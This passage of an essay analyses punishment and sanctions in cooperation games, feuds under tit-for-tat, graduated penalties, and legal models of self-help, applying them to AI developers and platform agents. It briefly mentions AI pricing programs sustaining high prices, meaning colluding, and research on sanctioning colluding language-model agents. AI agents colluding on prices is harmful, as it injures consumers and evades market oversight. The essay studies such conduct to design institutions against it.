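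Antisocial punishment also adds to the cost of enforcing a norm. A contributor who spends five tokens to punish a free rider may lose another fifteen if the free rider retaliates. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let the targets of punishment retaliate, participants punished free riders less and cooperated less.

### Whether it happens outside the laboratory

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, argued in 2012 that these experiments show what people will do when a researcher gives them a way to punish, but show little about how real groups sustain cooperation. He reviewed anthropological and historical evidence and found few cases of individuals punishing others at serious loss to themselves. Small societies rely mostly on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand little of the punisher. When they punish more harshly, they usually act together or leave it to a recognised authority.

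One reply is that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so observers would see little punishment even if the threat of it held the group together. This is a fair point, but norms do get broken in small societies, and Guala's evidence concerns what happens when they are.

Other replies to Guala cite specific cases. Fehr and Gächter recall the American fuel shortage of 1979, when motorists fought drivers who jumped the queue for petrol and one of them shot a queue-jumper dead. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) staged small breaches of norms, such as littering, in the main underground station in Athens. Some passengers rebuked the offenders, but most did not. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) found that the Turkana, herders in East Africa, beat or fine warriors who desert during a raid. The community decides on the penalty and carries it out, which is close to what Guala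 says usually happens. Henrich and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, found some willingness to punish at a cost in all 15 populations they studied, but they used experimental games, so the result doesn't answer Guala's objection.

Guala's objection seems right about individuals who punish alone and at a loss to themselves. It is a much weaker objection to punishment that a group organises. It may also matter less for AI agents than for villagers, because agents on a platform can use whatever means of punishment the operator has built, much as laboratory participants can use those the experimenter provides.

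### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an answer to second-order free riding: a metanorm, or a norm of punishing those who see a breach and let it pass. In his simulation, a defector gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. A witness can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. When this was the only form of punishment, the willingness to punish died out and the norm collapsed. The norm held when players could also give up 2 points to take 9 from a witness who had done nothing. A witness then does better to punish if the chance of losing 9 points for inaction is above 2/9, about 22 percent.

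But a player who punishes a witness for not punishing a defector also loses 2 points, and nobody punishes players who spare the witness. Axelrod's model avoids this problem by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, sets both the probability that a player punishes defectors and the probability that it punishes such witnesses. A player who punished only defectors would avoid the loss from punishing witnesses, but the model doesn't allow for such a player.

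People may lack the single trait that, in Axelrod's model, leads agents to punish both defectors and those who fail to punish defectors. In experiments by Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay (2008), participants did not punish those who had failed to punish or reward those who had punished, but they did support people who rewarded cooperators.

Computer scientists have tried to adapt metanorms to networks of software agents. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues list two obstacles in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*. Axelrod's norms collapse if the simulation runs for long enough, and every player must be able to see every breach, every punishment and every failure to punish. In a file-sharing network, for example, only the two parties to a download might know that one of them has refused to share.

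Enforcement also uses up resources. A file-sharer who blocks a free rider loses access to the few files the free rider offers. *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment* (Mahmoud, Miles and Luck, 2016) gave each agent a limited enforcement budget, renewed every round, and found that metanorms then establish a norm only in limited cases. Agents use the same budget to punish defectors and to punish witnesses who let a defection go unpunished, so they can run out before they have dealt with either. The paper proposes letting agents adjust the size of each penalty to their remaining budget.

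### Rewards for punishing

Punishers might recover their costs through a better reputation. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) found that people entrusted more money to someone who had paid to punish a selfish stranger, and that these punishers returned more of it. If this trust is worth five tokens to B, B no longer faces the second-order problem.

In the same experiments, though, punishing did much less for a person's reputation when observers could also see whether that person had helped somebody directly. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants thought no better of punishers than of people who did nothing. Punishment also earns credit when others see it and approve of it, so someone who wants the credit has reason to pick unpopular targets and ignore breaches that nobody else has noticed. In the 16-city experiment, all punishment was anonymous, so punishers could not earn credit for it.

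An outside institution could pay punishers. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population of defectors, plain cooperators, cooperators who punish and cooperators who reward. When the institution subsidised the punishers and rewarders, cooperation and total welfare rose substantially. Subsidising plain cooperators achieved little. When the institution penalised members for punishing or rewarding others, as a state might penalise vigilantes, cooperation fell.

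The subsidy closes the gap in earnings between punishers and cooperators who don't punish. But the institution is not a player in this model, so it always acts and no competitor can displace it. In practice, members have to fund such an institution, and each would prefer that the others pay.

### Punishing together

The cost to each punisher falls when several punish together. In a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, players first signal that they are willing to punish, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. Many people seem to like such an arrangement. In a 2019 study by Lucas Molleman and colleagues, the most common preference was to punish a person only if someone else did too.

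Requiring a minimum number of agents to agree before any of them punishes can remove the temptation to leave punishment to others. Suppose that B, C and D punish A only if all three agree to share the cost. If B refuses, nobody punishes A, and B earns 48 over the two rounds instead of 54.3. B can no longer earn 56 by leaving the punishment to C and D.

This works because enforcement needs all three members, which also gives each of them a veto. An ally of the offender can block enforcement by declining, and so can a member who is slow to reply. If the group lowers the threshold to two out of three, no single member has a veto, but each is again tempted to leave the punishing to the others. Signaling must also require some sacrifice, or members will promise to punish and then not do it. And when a group agrees on the wrong target, all its members punish an innocent party at once.

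Punishers can also spend less by choosing where to punish. Lee and colleagues placed their players on a grid, where each one interacts only with its neighbours. Some punishers doubled both the fine and their own cost whenever at least half of the group was cooperating. They could eliminate defectors with fines 10 to 20 percent lower than those needed by punishers who doubled their fines where cooperation was scarce. They wasted less on places where defectors were bound to win and spent more along the borders of those places, where a defector might switch to cooperating. This reduces the total cost of punishment but doesn't settle who bears it. In a harder version of the game, both designs failed and defectors took over once each fine cost the punisher about 0.7 of a normal contribution.

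### Paying in advance

Most large societies leave punishment to police or courts, which members fund before anyone breaks a rule. Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010) compared this central enforcement, which they call pool punishment, with peer punishment, in which individuals decide to punish and pay for it themselves.

Suppose the four players fund an enforcer who can spend five tokens per round. Each pays 1.25 tokens every round, whether or not anybody free-rides, so full cooperation leaves each with 30.75 tokens instead of 32. Peer punishers pay only after a breach. If breaches happen in one round out of ten, peer punishment costs the group an average of half a token per round, compared with five for the fund.

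With a punishment fund, everyone can see who has not paid, so the enforcer can fine them along with the free riders. Under peer punishment, a member who would never punish anyone looks just like a willing punisher as long as nobody breaks the norm. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, players who copy successful neighbours end up with central enforcement if the enforcer also punishes those who don't pay into the fund. The group then gives up some income in exchange for stability. If non-payers go unpunished, peer punishment does better.

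Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) found the same preference in an experiment. When the fund also penalised second-order free riders, most participants chose it over peer punishment, even though they had to pay for it when there was nobody to punish.

Central enforcement settles who will punish, but members then have to decide who controls the enforcer. They have to trust it to identify offenders correctly and to stop at the agreed penalty. It is also hard to start, because members can safely refuse to pay until it has enough money to fine them. Competing developers would have to agree on the fee, the rules and the person in charge before the first breach, when each can still hope to do better without central enforcement.

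### Punishment can stabilise anything

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) studied groups whose members punish those who break a norm, those who fail to punish the breach, and those who fail to punish the non-punishers. If the punishment is severe enough, nobody gains by breaking the norm or by failing to punish, and cooperation is stable even in large groups. Second-order free riding disappears because failing to punish is itself punished at every level, including the failure to punish non-punishers, which Axelrod's model left unpunished.

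The argument does not depend on what the norm requires. Suppose the four players must each destroy 5 tokens per round, which benefits no one. If a player refuses, each of the other three spends 1 token on punishment and the refuser loses 9. If one of the three doesn't punish, they save 1 token but another player takes 3 from them. Everyone therefore complies and nobody has to punish, but each player is 5 tokens poorer every round than they would be without the norm.

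The folk theorem already allows bad arrangements, but only those that leave each player with more than the minimax payoff. In the plain public goods game, a player can always secure 20 tokens by contributing nothing, so no threat can hold anyone below that. Adding a punishment stage makes better outcomes possible, but also worse ones, because a player who keeps all 20 tokens can still end up with fewer when the others take some away.

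High compliance therefore shows that a threat works, but not that the norm is worth having. The pricing programs described earlier complied very well with a norm of keeping prices high. A platform operator who sees every agent following a rule still has to find out whether the rule makes the agents and their principals better off.

Enforcing even a good norm can use up much of what the norm gains. In Lo Iacono and colleagues' study in Utrecht and Warsaw, members of the communities with sanctions contributed almost the same amount in the last round, 18.2 tokens in Utrecht and 18.0 in Warsaw. At that level, each member should earn about 51 tokens before any punishment. They earned 49.1 in Utrecht and 45.8 in Warsaw, so punishment destroyed about 2 tokens per member in Utrecht and 5 in Warsaw. The loss in Warsaw was more than half of what the group had gained by contributing more than people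 in the communities without sanctions.

Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found in simulations that peer punishment produced the most cooperation, but peer reward was better for welfare, which they measured as everyone's combined payoff minus what the institution spent.

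## What separates a rule-based sanction from retaliation

A rule known in advance sets the trigger, size and end of a rule-based sanction, whereas in retaliation the injured party decides all three after the injury. Whether the target of a sanction retaliates depends partly on whether it can tell a penalty from an attack. A player who loses tokens to an unexplained punishment may retaliate, as many participants in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's 16-city experiment apparently did, and the group then loses tokens to two punishments instead of one.

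### Five tests of predictability

Suppose that a platform mutes a marketing agent for making deceptive product claims. Five questions show how closely the penalty follows a rule:

- Did the platform announce the penalty before the agent posted?
- Does defined conduct trigger the mute, such as quoting a price the shop doesn't charge, or is "misbehaviour" enough?
- Does the length of the mute follow a schedule?
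- Would any other agent get the same mute for the same post, even if it worked for the platform's biggest advertiser?
- Does the mute have a stated end?

Most penalties meet some of these tests, or meet them partly:

| Penalty | Announced | Defined trigger | Scheduled size | Same for everyone | Stated end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee in a standard contract | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
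| 24-hour mute by an unpublished spam filter | no | yes | yes | yes | yes, but the target doesn't know it |
| Suspension under a clause that allows it "for any reason" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Grim trigger, declared at the start | yes | yes | yes | only for injuries to the punisher | no |
| Tit-for-tat | seldom | yes | yes | only for injuries to the punisher | yes |

The spam filter applies its rule strictly, but this is little help to an agent that can't find out what the rule is. The suspension clause is public, but it doesn't make clear what to avoid.

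A penalty can pass all five tests and still be unjust. For example, a platform could publish a schedule of fines for criticising its owner and apply it evenly. The tests also don't determine who has the authority to punish.

Tit-for-tat is the hardest case in the table to classify. A player who follows it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a partner can predict its every response after a few rounds. But it enforces no norm that a third party could appeal to. If B plays tit-for-tat and A cheats C, B does nothing. B also punishes every defection by A, including one that responds to B's own defection.

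Much human punishment may be personal in this way. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish to uphold a group norm or to get better treatment for themselves. Wherever the two explanations predicted different behavior, participants acted as if they wanted better treatment.

### How one mistake starts a feud

Suppose two developers, A and B, play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In round 2, A defects by mistake, perhaps by releasing a model before the outside testers have finished.

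| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

Neither developer meant to cheat, yet they now take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. Another mistake can end the feud or deepen it. If the one due to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the one due to cooperate defects, both then defect and earn 1 each per round until yet another mistake breaks the deadlock. When mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the pair spends a quarter of a long game cooperating, half of it taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection:

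0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25

*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) shows that two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes each earn the average of the game's four payoffs in the long run, the same as if each had tossed a coin every round. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in a long enough game, because the mistakes that end feuds become rarer too.

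Players do worse if they sometimes defect by accident but never cooperate by accident, because they eventually reach mutual defection and stay there, earning 1 each. This case may be closer to the developers' situation, since a company is more likely to miss a test by accident than to run one by accident.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of players who made mistakes and whose strategies spread in proportion to their earnings. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) repeated the simulation with 121 strategies. Tit-for-tat first drove out the defectors, and then more forgiving versions replaced it one after another. The process stopped with players who forgave roughly one defection in three. When 1 percent of moves are mistakes, two players who forgive at that rate average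 about 2.97, which recovers nearly all of the loss.

Forgiving more often than that would make cheating profitable. A player who cheats once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 and risks losing 3 in the next round. If the partner forgives with probability f, the expected loss is 3(1 − f), so cheating doesn't pay when

3(1 − f) ≥ 2, or f ≤ 1/3

*Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a set of lecture notes, gives a general formula that also yields 1/3 at these payoffs. The calculation assumes perfectly patient players. At a discount factor of 0.9, the forgiveness rate f can be at most about 0.26, but players who forgive one defection in four still average 2.96. The best rate also depends on which players interact. When Grim placed the players on a grid where they interacted only with their neighbours, the most successful strategy forgave two defections in three.

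Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and otherwise switches. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. But a partner who always defects alternates between earning 5 and 1, so it averages 3, the same as an honest partner. Imhof and colleagues add that the strategy doesn't correct mistakes when players take turns, as AI agents usually do.

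A rule can keep a mistake from starting a feud by specifying which defections count as breaches. Under Farrell and Maskin's penance rule, for example, the offender cooperates for a round while the victim defects, and the victim's defection doesn't count as a breach. Each player then loses 1 unit over two rounds because of the mistake.

| Response to a defection | Average per round with 1% mistakes | Average for a partner who always defects |
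|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | about 1 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three | 2.97 | about 2.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | about 3 |
| One round of penance | 2.98 | about 1 |

According to Hilbe (2018), the difficulty with forgiveness is forgiving enough to avoid vendettas without giving constant defectors an advantage. The penance rule largely avoids this difficulty, but it requires both sides to agree on who broke the norm. If B defects to collect penance for a test it wrongly believes A skipped, A sees an unprovoked breach and demands penance from B.

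### A common list of wrongs

Larger groups have the same difficulty when punishment needs several members. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory of law around this problem. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they assume neither a central authority that can punish nor citizens who are inclined to obey. Ordinary people punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations. Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* shows that this can deter wrongdoing if some institution supplies a common way of classifying conduct as wrongful or not, even if that institution punishes nobody.

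Suppose that B, C and D punish a free rider only if all three agree that it broke the norm. If each independently recognises a breach 80 percent of the time, all three recognise it only 51 percent of the time. The penalty must then be at least 23.4 tokens to cancel a gain of 12. With a public list that all three interpret the same way, a penalty of 12 is nearly enough. Under private judgement, a member who punishes alone also looks like an aggressor to the others.

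Hadfield and Weingast argue that the needs of group members who punish together explain several features of legal systems: generality, impersonality, stability and an open process. Members can't coordinate on rules that change every week or that they learn about only after the event. General rules also let them classify cases that nobody foresaw. Impersonality matters because members give something up when they join a boycott, and they have more reason to join if the same rule will protect them when they are the victims.

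The argument seems stronger for publicity and stability than for impersonality. If three large developers can punish a small one without anyone else's help, they have little need to offer it protection in return. They could publish a rule that exempted them and still coordinate on enforcing it.

AI developers would need to put much of their effort into defining terms. For example, a promise to let outsiders test every "new model" is hard to enforce until the parties agree on whether an existing model with further training counts as new. AI agents on a platform can consult a single public register of rules and rulings more easily than developers can, although two agents may still interpret the same rule differently.

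### Penalties that start small

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described groups that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. Zosh, Pape and colleagues report in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (2024) that she drew eight design principles from hundreds of case studies. One is graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and grow with repeated or more serious violations.

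In some Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, guards patrolled the common land and could demand cash or sake from someone they caught cutting plants out of season. For more serious offences, the village could confiscate the harvest or the tools, and eventually ostracise the offender. Ostrom argues that a small penalty reminds an occasional offender of the rule and reassures them that the guards are catching other people. A heavy fine for a single lapse could make a generally cooperative neighbour resentful.

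Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's design principles well supported. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker than this suggests, because successful groups usually followed several of the principles at once and no one assigned the penalties at random. It is therefore hard to tell how much starting with a small fine contributed. Zosh and colleagues studied penalties separately in a simulation of learning agents that share a resource, and the computational planner that chose the penalties arrived at graduated ones.

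The public goods game shows what graduation can save. Let a free rider gain 12 tokens per round and face a 50 percent chance of punishment in each, while a player who contributes faces a 5 percent chance of punishment by mistake. Compare a flat penalty of 26.7 tokens with a schedule of 4 tokens for the first offence, 12 for the second and 36 for each one after that:

| Over ten rounds | Flat penalty | Graduated penalty |
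|---|---|---|
| Free rider's gain from holding back | 120 | 120 |
| Free rider's expected penalties | 133 | 124 |
| Contributor's expected penalties | 13.3 | 3.1 |

Both schemes make it unprofitable to free-ride for all ten rounds, but the graduated one takes less than a quarter as much from innocent players. Its weakness is that the first penalty is small. A player who free-rides until the first penalty and then stops does so for two rounds on average, gaining 24 tokens and losing 4 to the penalty. The graduated scheme therefore suits groups in which most first offences are mistakes, or in which people care about more than the payoff.

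Penalties may not deter AI agents. *Deliberative Curation (2026)*, a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, adopts Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions but warns against relying on deterrence. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't learn from its first penalty, and it has little social standing to lose. The protocol can therefore also quarantine an agent to limit the damage, reducing the weight of its votes and sending its contributions to a low-priority review queue. Quarantine doesn't count as an escalation of penalties, and the agent can return to full participation once it, or the company running it, has repaired the fault.

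### Telling offenders which norm they broke

A small fine can remind someone of a rule only if they know what the fine was for. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) simulated the difference this knowledge makes. Agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, and cooperators could then impose a loss on partners who had defected. Defectors lost points under both bare punishment and norm-signalling sanctions, but with the latter they also learned that they had violated a norm.

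Each agent kept a score between 0 and 1 for how important the norm seemed in its group. A higher score made the agent more likely to cooperate regardless of the payoffs. Seeing a defection go unpunished lowered the score, while a norm-signalling sanction raised it three times as much as punishment alone did.

A penalty of 5 points produced cooperation with or without a norm-signalling message. A penalty of 3 worked only with the message, even though it should have been enough alone, since it left a defector with 2 points and cooperating earned 3. Sanctions with the message took a total of 7.9 points per time step from the group, compared with 24.4 for bare punishment, because agents had to punish far less often. When new free riders joined, cooperation survived up to 200 of them with the message but collapsed after 100 under bare punishment.

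Villatoro and colleagues built much of this advantage into the model by giving the message three times the weight. They based the weights on experiments with people, but the simulation can't show that other agents would weigh the message as heavily. The agents also ignored the cost when deciding whether to punish, so the model has no second-order free riding.

Laboratory experiments with people provide better evidence. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) found that combining punishment with a statement of the norm led to higher and steadier cooperation than either did alone, at a lower cost to the group. This may be partly because the message makes retaliation less likely. In *The Normative Power of Sanction*, Andrighetto and Villatoro suggest that people more readily accept a penalty that responds to a broken norm than one that responds to a personal injury.

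A sanction also has to convince the target that it did something wrong. In Alam and Rai's experiments (*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 2025), paying bystanders to punish selfish players made the punished players contribute less to others. Alam and Rai's explanation is that punishment no longer shows the target that it did something wrong when the punisher profits from it. This complicates the case for subsidising punishers, which raised cooperation in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation. Groups in Alam and Rai's experiments didn't notice the problem and paid for severe punishment, which reduced their own welfare.

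### Sanctions designed for AI agents

In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues point out that AI agents that behave well individually can still exhaust a shared resource, such as computing power, or set off a cascade of punishments. They argue that researchers should study the institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than calling for more punishment.

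A sanction is presumably interpretable if the agent and its principal can tell which conduct drew it. An agent whose posts stop reaching anyone, with no reason given, might conclude that its prices were too high and lower them. Proportionality is a separate requirement from the schedule test because a schedule can set the wrong size of penalty, such as a permanent ban for one late reply. Reversibility requires more than a stated end. A one-day mute ends on time, but an agent muted by mistake can't get the day's sales back, whereas a platform that holds a deposit can return it. Legitimacy concerns whether the punisher had any right to act, which none of the five tests covers.

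The paper proposes experiments that place the same models under different institutions and vary the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement method and how agents can return after a penalty. Until researchers run such experiments, we can't say which of the four properties matters most to an AI agent, or whether language models respond to them as people do.

*Institutional AI (2026)* applies a system of sanctions to language-model agents that might collude in a simulated market. Its main component is a public document, called a governance graph, that lists the permitted states an agent can be in, what moves an agent between them, the sanctions, and the ways back to good standing. Software applies the document to evidence of collusion and records each decision in a log that nobody can later alter. Such a document can satisfy all five tests. The design also prevents anyone from changing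 the document, which protects agents from rules rewritten to catch them but also preserves any mistakes in the rules.

### The case for discretion

A party that knows the exact penalty can treat it as a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known example in 2000. When Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine made them feel they were paying for the extra time. The fine would have passed all five tests. A developer that stands to gain $150 million by skipping a safety test would likewise skip it and pay a fixed $100 million penalty.

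People can also learn from a fixed rule how much they can defect without being punished. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a partner who defects every second round never triggers a response. That partner averages 4 per round, while the lenient player averages 1.5. Hilbe notes that tit-for-two-tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament if someone had entered it, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as resistant to exploitation. That description is accurate against a partner who always defects, but not against one who defects every second round.

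However, an uncertain penalty can deter more than a predictable one. A guaranteed fine of 24 tokens and a 50% chance of a 48-token fine have the same expected cost, but a risk-averse party will fear the second more. A punisher with discretion can also adjust to circumstances. In a second version of Villatoro and colleagues' simulation, agents raised the penalty when defections increased and lowered it when they fell, which cut the cost of bare punishment from 24.4 points per time step to 10.9.

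These objections do show that predictability isn't enough. The day-care fine was low and came with no explanation of why lateness mattered. But a rule can set a penalty above the expected gain from a violation, raise it for repeat violations and state the norm behind it, all without giving the enforcer discretion.

A published rule can keep most of the benefits of uncertainty. Tax authorities publish the tax code but not the names of the people they will audit. Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three works similarly, because the partner can know the odds of punishment but not whether a particular defection will be punished. A partner who defects every second round averages 3 points a round, no more than one who always cooperates. Uncertainty about what counts as a breach is much more harmful than uncertainty about enforcement. It makes compliant parties more likely to be penalized,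 which weakens deterrence, and it discourages useful conduct close to what the rule forbids. It also gives anyone who is punished a reason to suspect an attack. Nobody knows whether language-model agents share the human dislike of gambles that makes vague threats work.

Villatoro and colleagues' agents adjusted their penalties to circumstances using a fixed formula, which a platform could publish. But when the agents used punishment alone, the penalty kept falling as defectors disappeared, until defecting became worthwhile again, so defection rose and fell in cycles.

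The best argument for discretion is that no list of rules foresees every case. An enforcer needs some room for mercy, but the rules can allow it to reduce the scheduled penalty, with a published reason, without ever allowing it to exceed that penalty. Ostrom retells a case from the Japanese village of Hirano, where many villagers entered the commons before the opening date to cut poles their vegetables urgently needed. The offenders made a small donation to the local school instead of receiving the usual penalty. Everyone knew why the penalty was so light, so presumably nobody took it as permission to cut early in an ordinary year.

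## When one party may impose costs on another

Suppose several developers have agreed to outside testing of their models, and one of them, B, releases a model without the tests. Another, A, responds by shutting B out of a database of security flaws that the group maintains. Even if a published rule fixed this penalty in advance, B can ask what gives A the right to impose it.

A's defence would rest on something like these five premises:

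1. **Notice:** B knew of the norm beforehand or had accepted it.
2. **Proof:** The evidence that B broke the norm meets a stated standard.
3. **Necessity:** A tried milder means, such as a complaint, or they would have failed.
4. **Proportion:** The cost to B fits the breach and ends when B complies.
5. **Authority:** A has a recognised right to enforce the norm and must answer for its mistakes.

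According to this argument, A may impose the cost if all five hold. It doesn't follow that A must impose it, or that doing so would be wise.

### Objections to the premises

A developer that never joined the pact can object that knowing about other companies' promise doesn't bind it to that promise. One answer comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who suggested in 1955 that people who benefit from others' restraint owe the same restraint in return. An outsider benefits from the public trust that the other developers' tests create, so it should run the tests too.

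In 1974, Robert Nozick argued against the idea that people who benefit from a shared scheme must contribute to it. He imagined a neighbourhood whose residents take turns giving up a day to entertain the rest over a public address system. You have enjoyed listening, but you never asked for the broadcasts, and it seems wrong for the neighbours to force you to take a turn. The example does show that receiving a benefit isn't enough to create an obligation. But someone who skips a turn harms nobody, whereas a company that breaks into other people's computers harms those people, and it is bound by the norm against that even if it never agreed to it. Skipping a safety test falls between these cases, because it puts strangers at risk but may never harm them.

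Platforms can require agents to accept their rules before entering. This consent is weaker if an agent's customers all use one platform, because the agent has little choice but to join. David Hume argued similarly in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship asleep hardly consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Platforms should also notify the agent's principal of the rules, since the agent may remember nothing from one session to the next.

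The objection to the proof premise is that there is often no court to decide whether a breach occurred. A must then weigh the evidence itself, but it can at least hold itself to a fixed standard. Suppose that punishing an innocent party is k times as bad as letting a breach go unpunished. A should punish only if the probability of a breach is at least

k/(k + 1)

If k is 9, A needs to be 90 percent sure. An automated alarm often provides much less certainty than that. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 transactions between agents are dishonest, and a monitor catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones, or about 20. Fewer than half of the flagged transactions are then dishonest. A could still overrate its evidence when applying the formula, though it would be more careful if it had to compensate B for a false accusation.

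The necessity requirement makes it hard to decide when A may act. A complaint gives B a chance to explain or put things right, but also time to destroy evidence or finish what it was doing. A can always claim that milder means would have failed, since nobody can check. A reasonable compromise is to let A act at once to stop further damage, but require it to complain before doing anything more.

A penalty proportionate to the harm can be too small to deter. In the public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens and costs the other three players 24 in total. A penalty of 24 tokens deters free riding only if the chance of punishment is at least 50 percent. At 25 percent, the penalty must be 48 tokens, twice the harm, so a player who is caught is also punished for breaches that the group missed. Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter free riding.

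Some breaches also can't be undone. If B has let the public download an untested model, it can't recall the copies, and a penalty that lasts until B undoes the breach would never end. The group would have to define compliance as something B can still do, such as running the tests, publishing the results and paying for any damage.

The objection to the authority premise is that no one has authorised anybody to impose costs. John Locke argued in 1689 that without a government everyone may punish breaches of natural law. He conceded that people judge badly in their own cases, and gave this as a reason for having governments. If A needs a mandate from a recognised authority, a group without such an authority can never start enforcing its norms, but if A doesn't need one, any company can make itself an enforcer.

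It seems more sensible to require less formal authority from an enforcer that is more accountable. A could make itself accountable by publishing its reasons, accepting outside review and agreeing in advance to pay for mistakes. It has a weaker case for acting alone when a public body can act instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A competitor with the same complaint could take its evidence to the state.

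### Two legal models of self-help

Governments have long faced these problems, because no world police force enforces what one state owes another. International law allows a wronged state to take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted conditions for this in articles 49 to 54 of its articles on state responsibility. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is stricter. Article 22 of its dispute rules lets a government restrict trade with another that has lost a case and not complied, but only with the WTO's permission.

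| Premise | Countermeasures | WTO retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The obligation already bound the target | Members accepted the rules when they joined |
| Proof | The injured state judges, at its own risk | A panel rules on the breach |
| Necessity | A demand and an offer to negotiate come first, except for urgent measures | The loser gets time to comply, then talks on compensation |
| Proportion | The cost matches the injury and ends with compliance | The cost equals the lost trade and ends with compliance |
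| Authority | Being the injured state is enough | The members' Dispute Settlement Body gives permission |

A 1978 dispute over airline routes shows how countermeasures work. France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving its passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and the United States responded by preparing to ban Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitration before the ban began, and the tribunal later found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate. The threat led to a hearing, which a complaint alone might not have done.

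The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require a state's countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how grave the wrong was and what rights are at stake. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory in 1992. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty governing the project, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. By the same standard, withholding a joint research database from a developer is easier to defend than cutting off its electricity.

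Two of the Articles fill gaps in the five premises. Article 50 rules out some means, including force and violations of fundamental human rights, however serious the wrong, whereas the five premises would allow A to forge documents about B if the damage were proportionate. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against the responsible state, so under the same rule an enforcer couldn't pressure B by harming B's customers.

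Article 54 leaves open whether states that suffered no injury may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, which matters to any group that relies on bystanders to enforce its norms. The Articles are also not a treaty. As Tams (2002) recounts, the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments, although courts have since relied on many of them as a statement of existing law.

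The WTO relies on its members to carry out penalties, but it doesn't let the victim judge whether there was a breach. A government that wins a case must first give the loser a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If the loser doesn't comply in that time, the two sides discuss compensation. If they can't agree, the winner may ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, for permission to retaliate. The body grants it unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse. The target can have arbitrators review the amount of retaliation.

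In a dispute over European import rules for bananas, the United States asked to restrict trade worth $520 million a year. In 1999 the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. If the United States had judged its own injury, it would have restricted more than two and a half times as much trade. This is only one case, and a government that expects arbitrators to reduce its claim has reason to inflate it. But the case suggests that an injured party shouldn't set the penalty alone.

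In 2000, Ecuador won permission to retaliate over the same rules, for up to $201.6 million a year, but never used it. A small country that restricts imports from Europe hurts its own businesses and consumers, probably more than it hurts European exporters, and having permission doesn't reduce that harm. Similarly, a small AI company with the right to cut off a large supplier would probably hurt itself more than the supplier by doing so.

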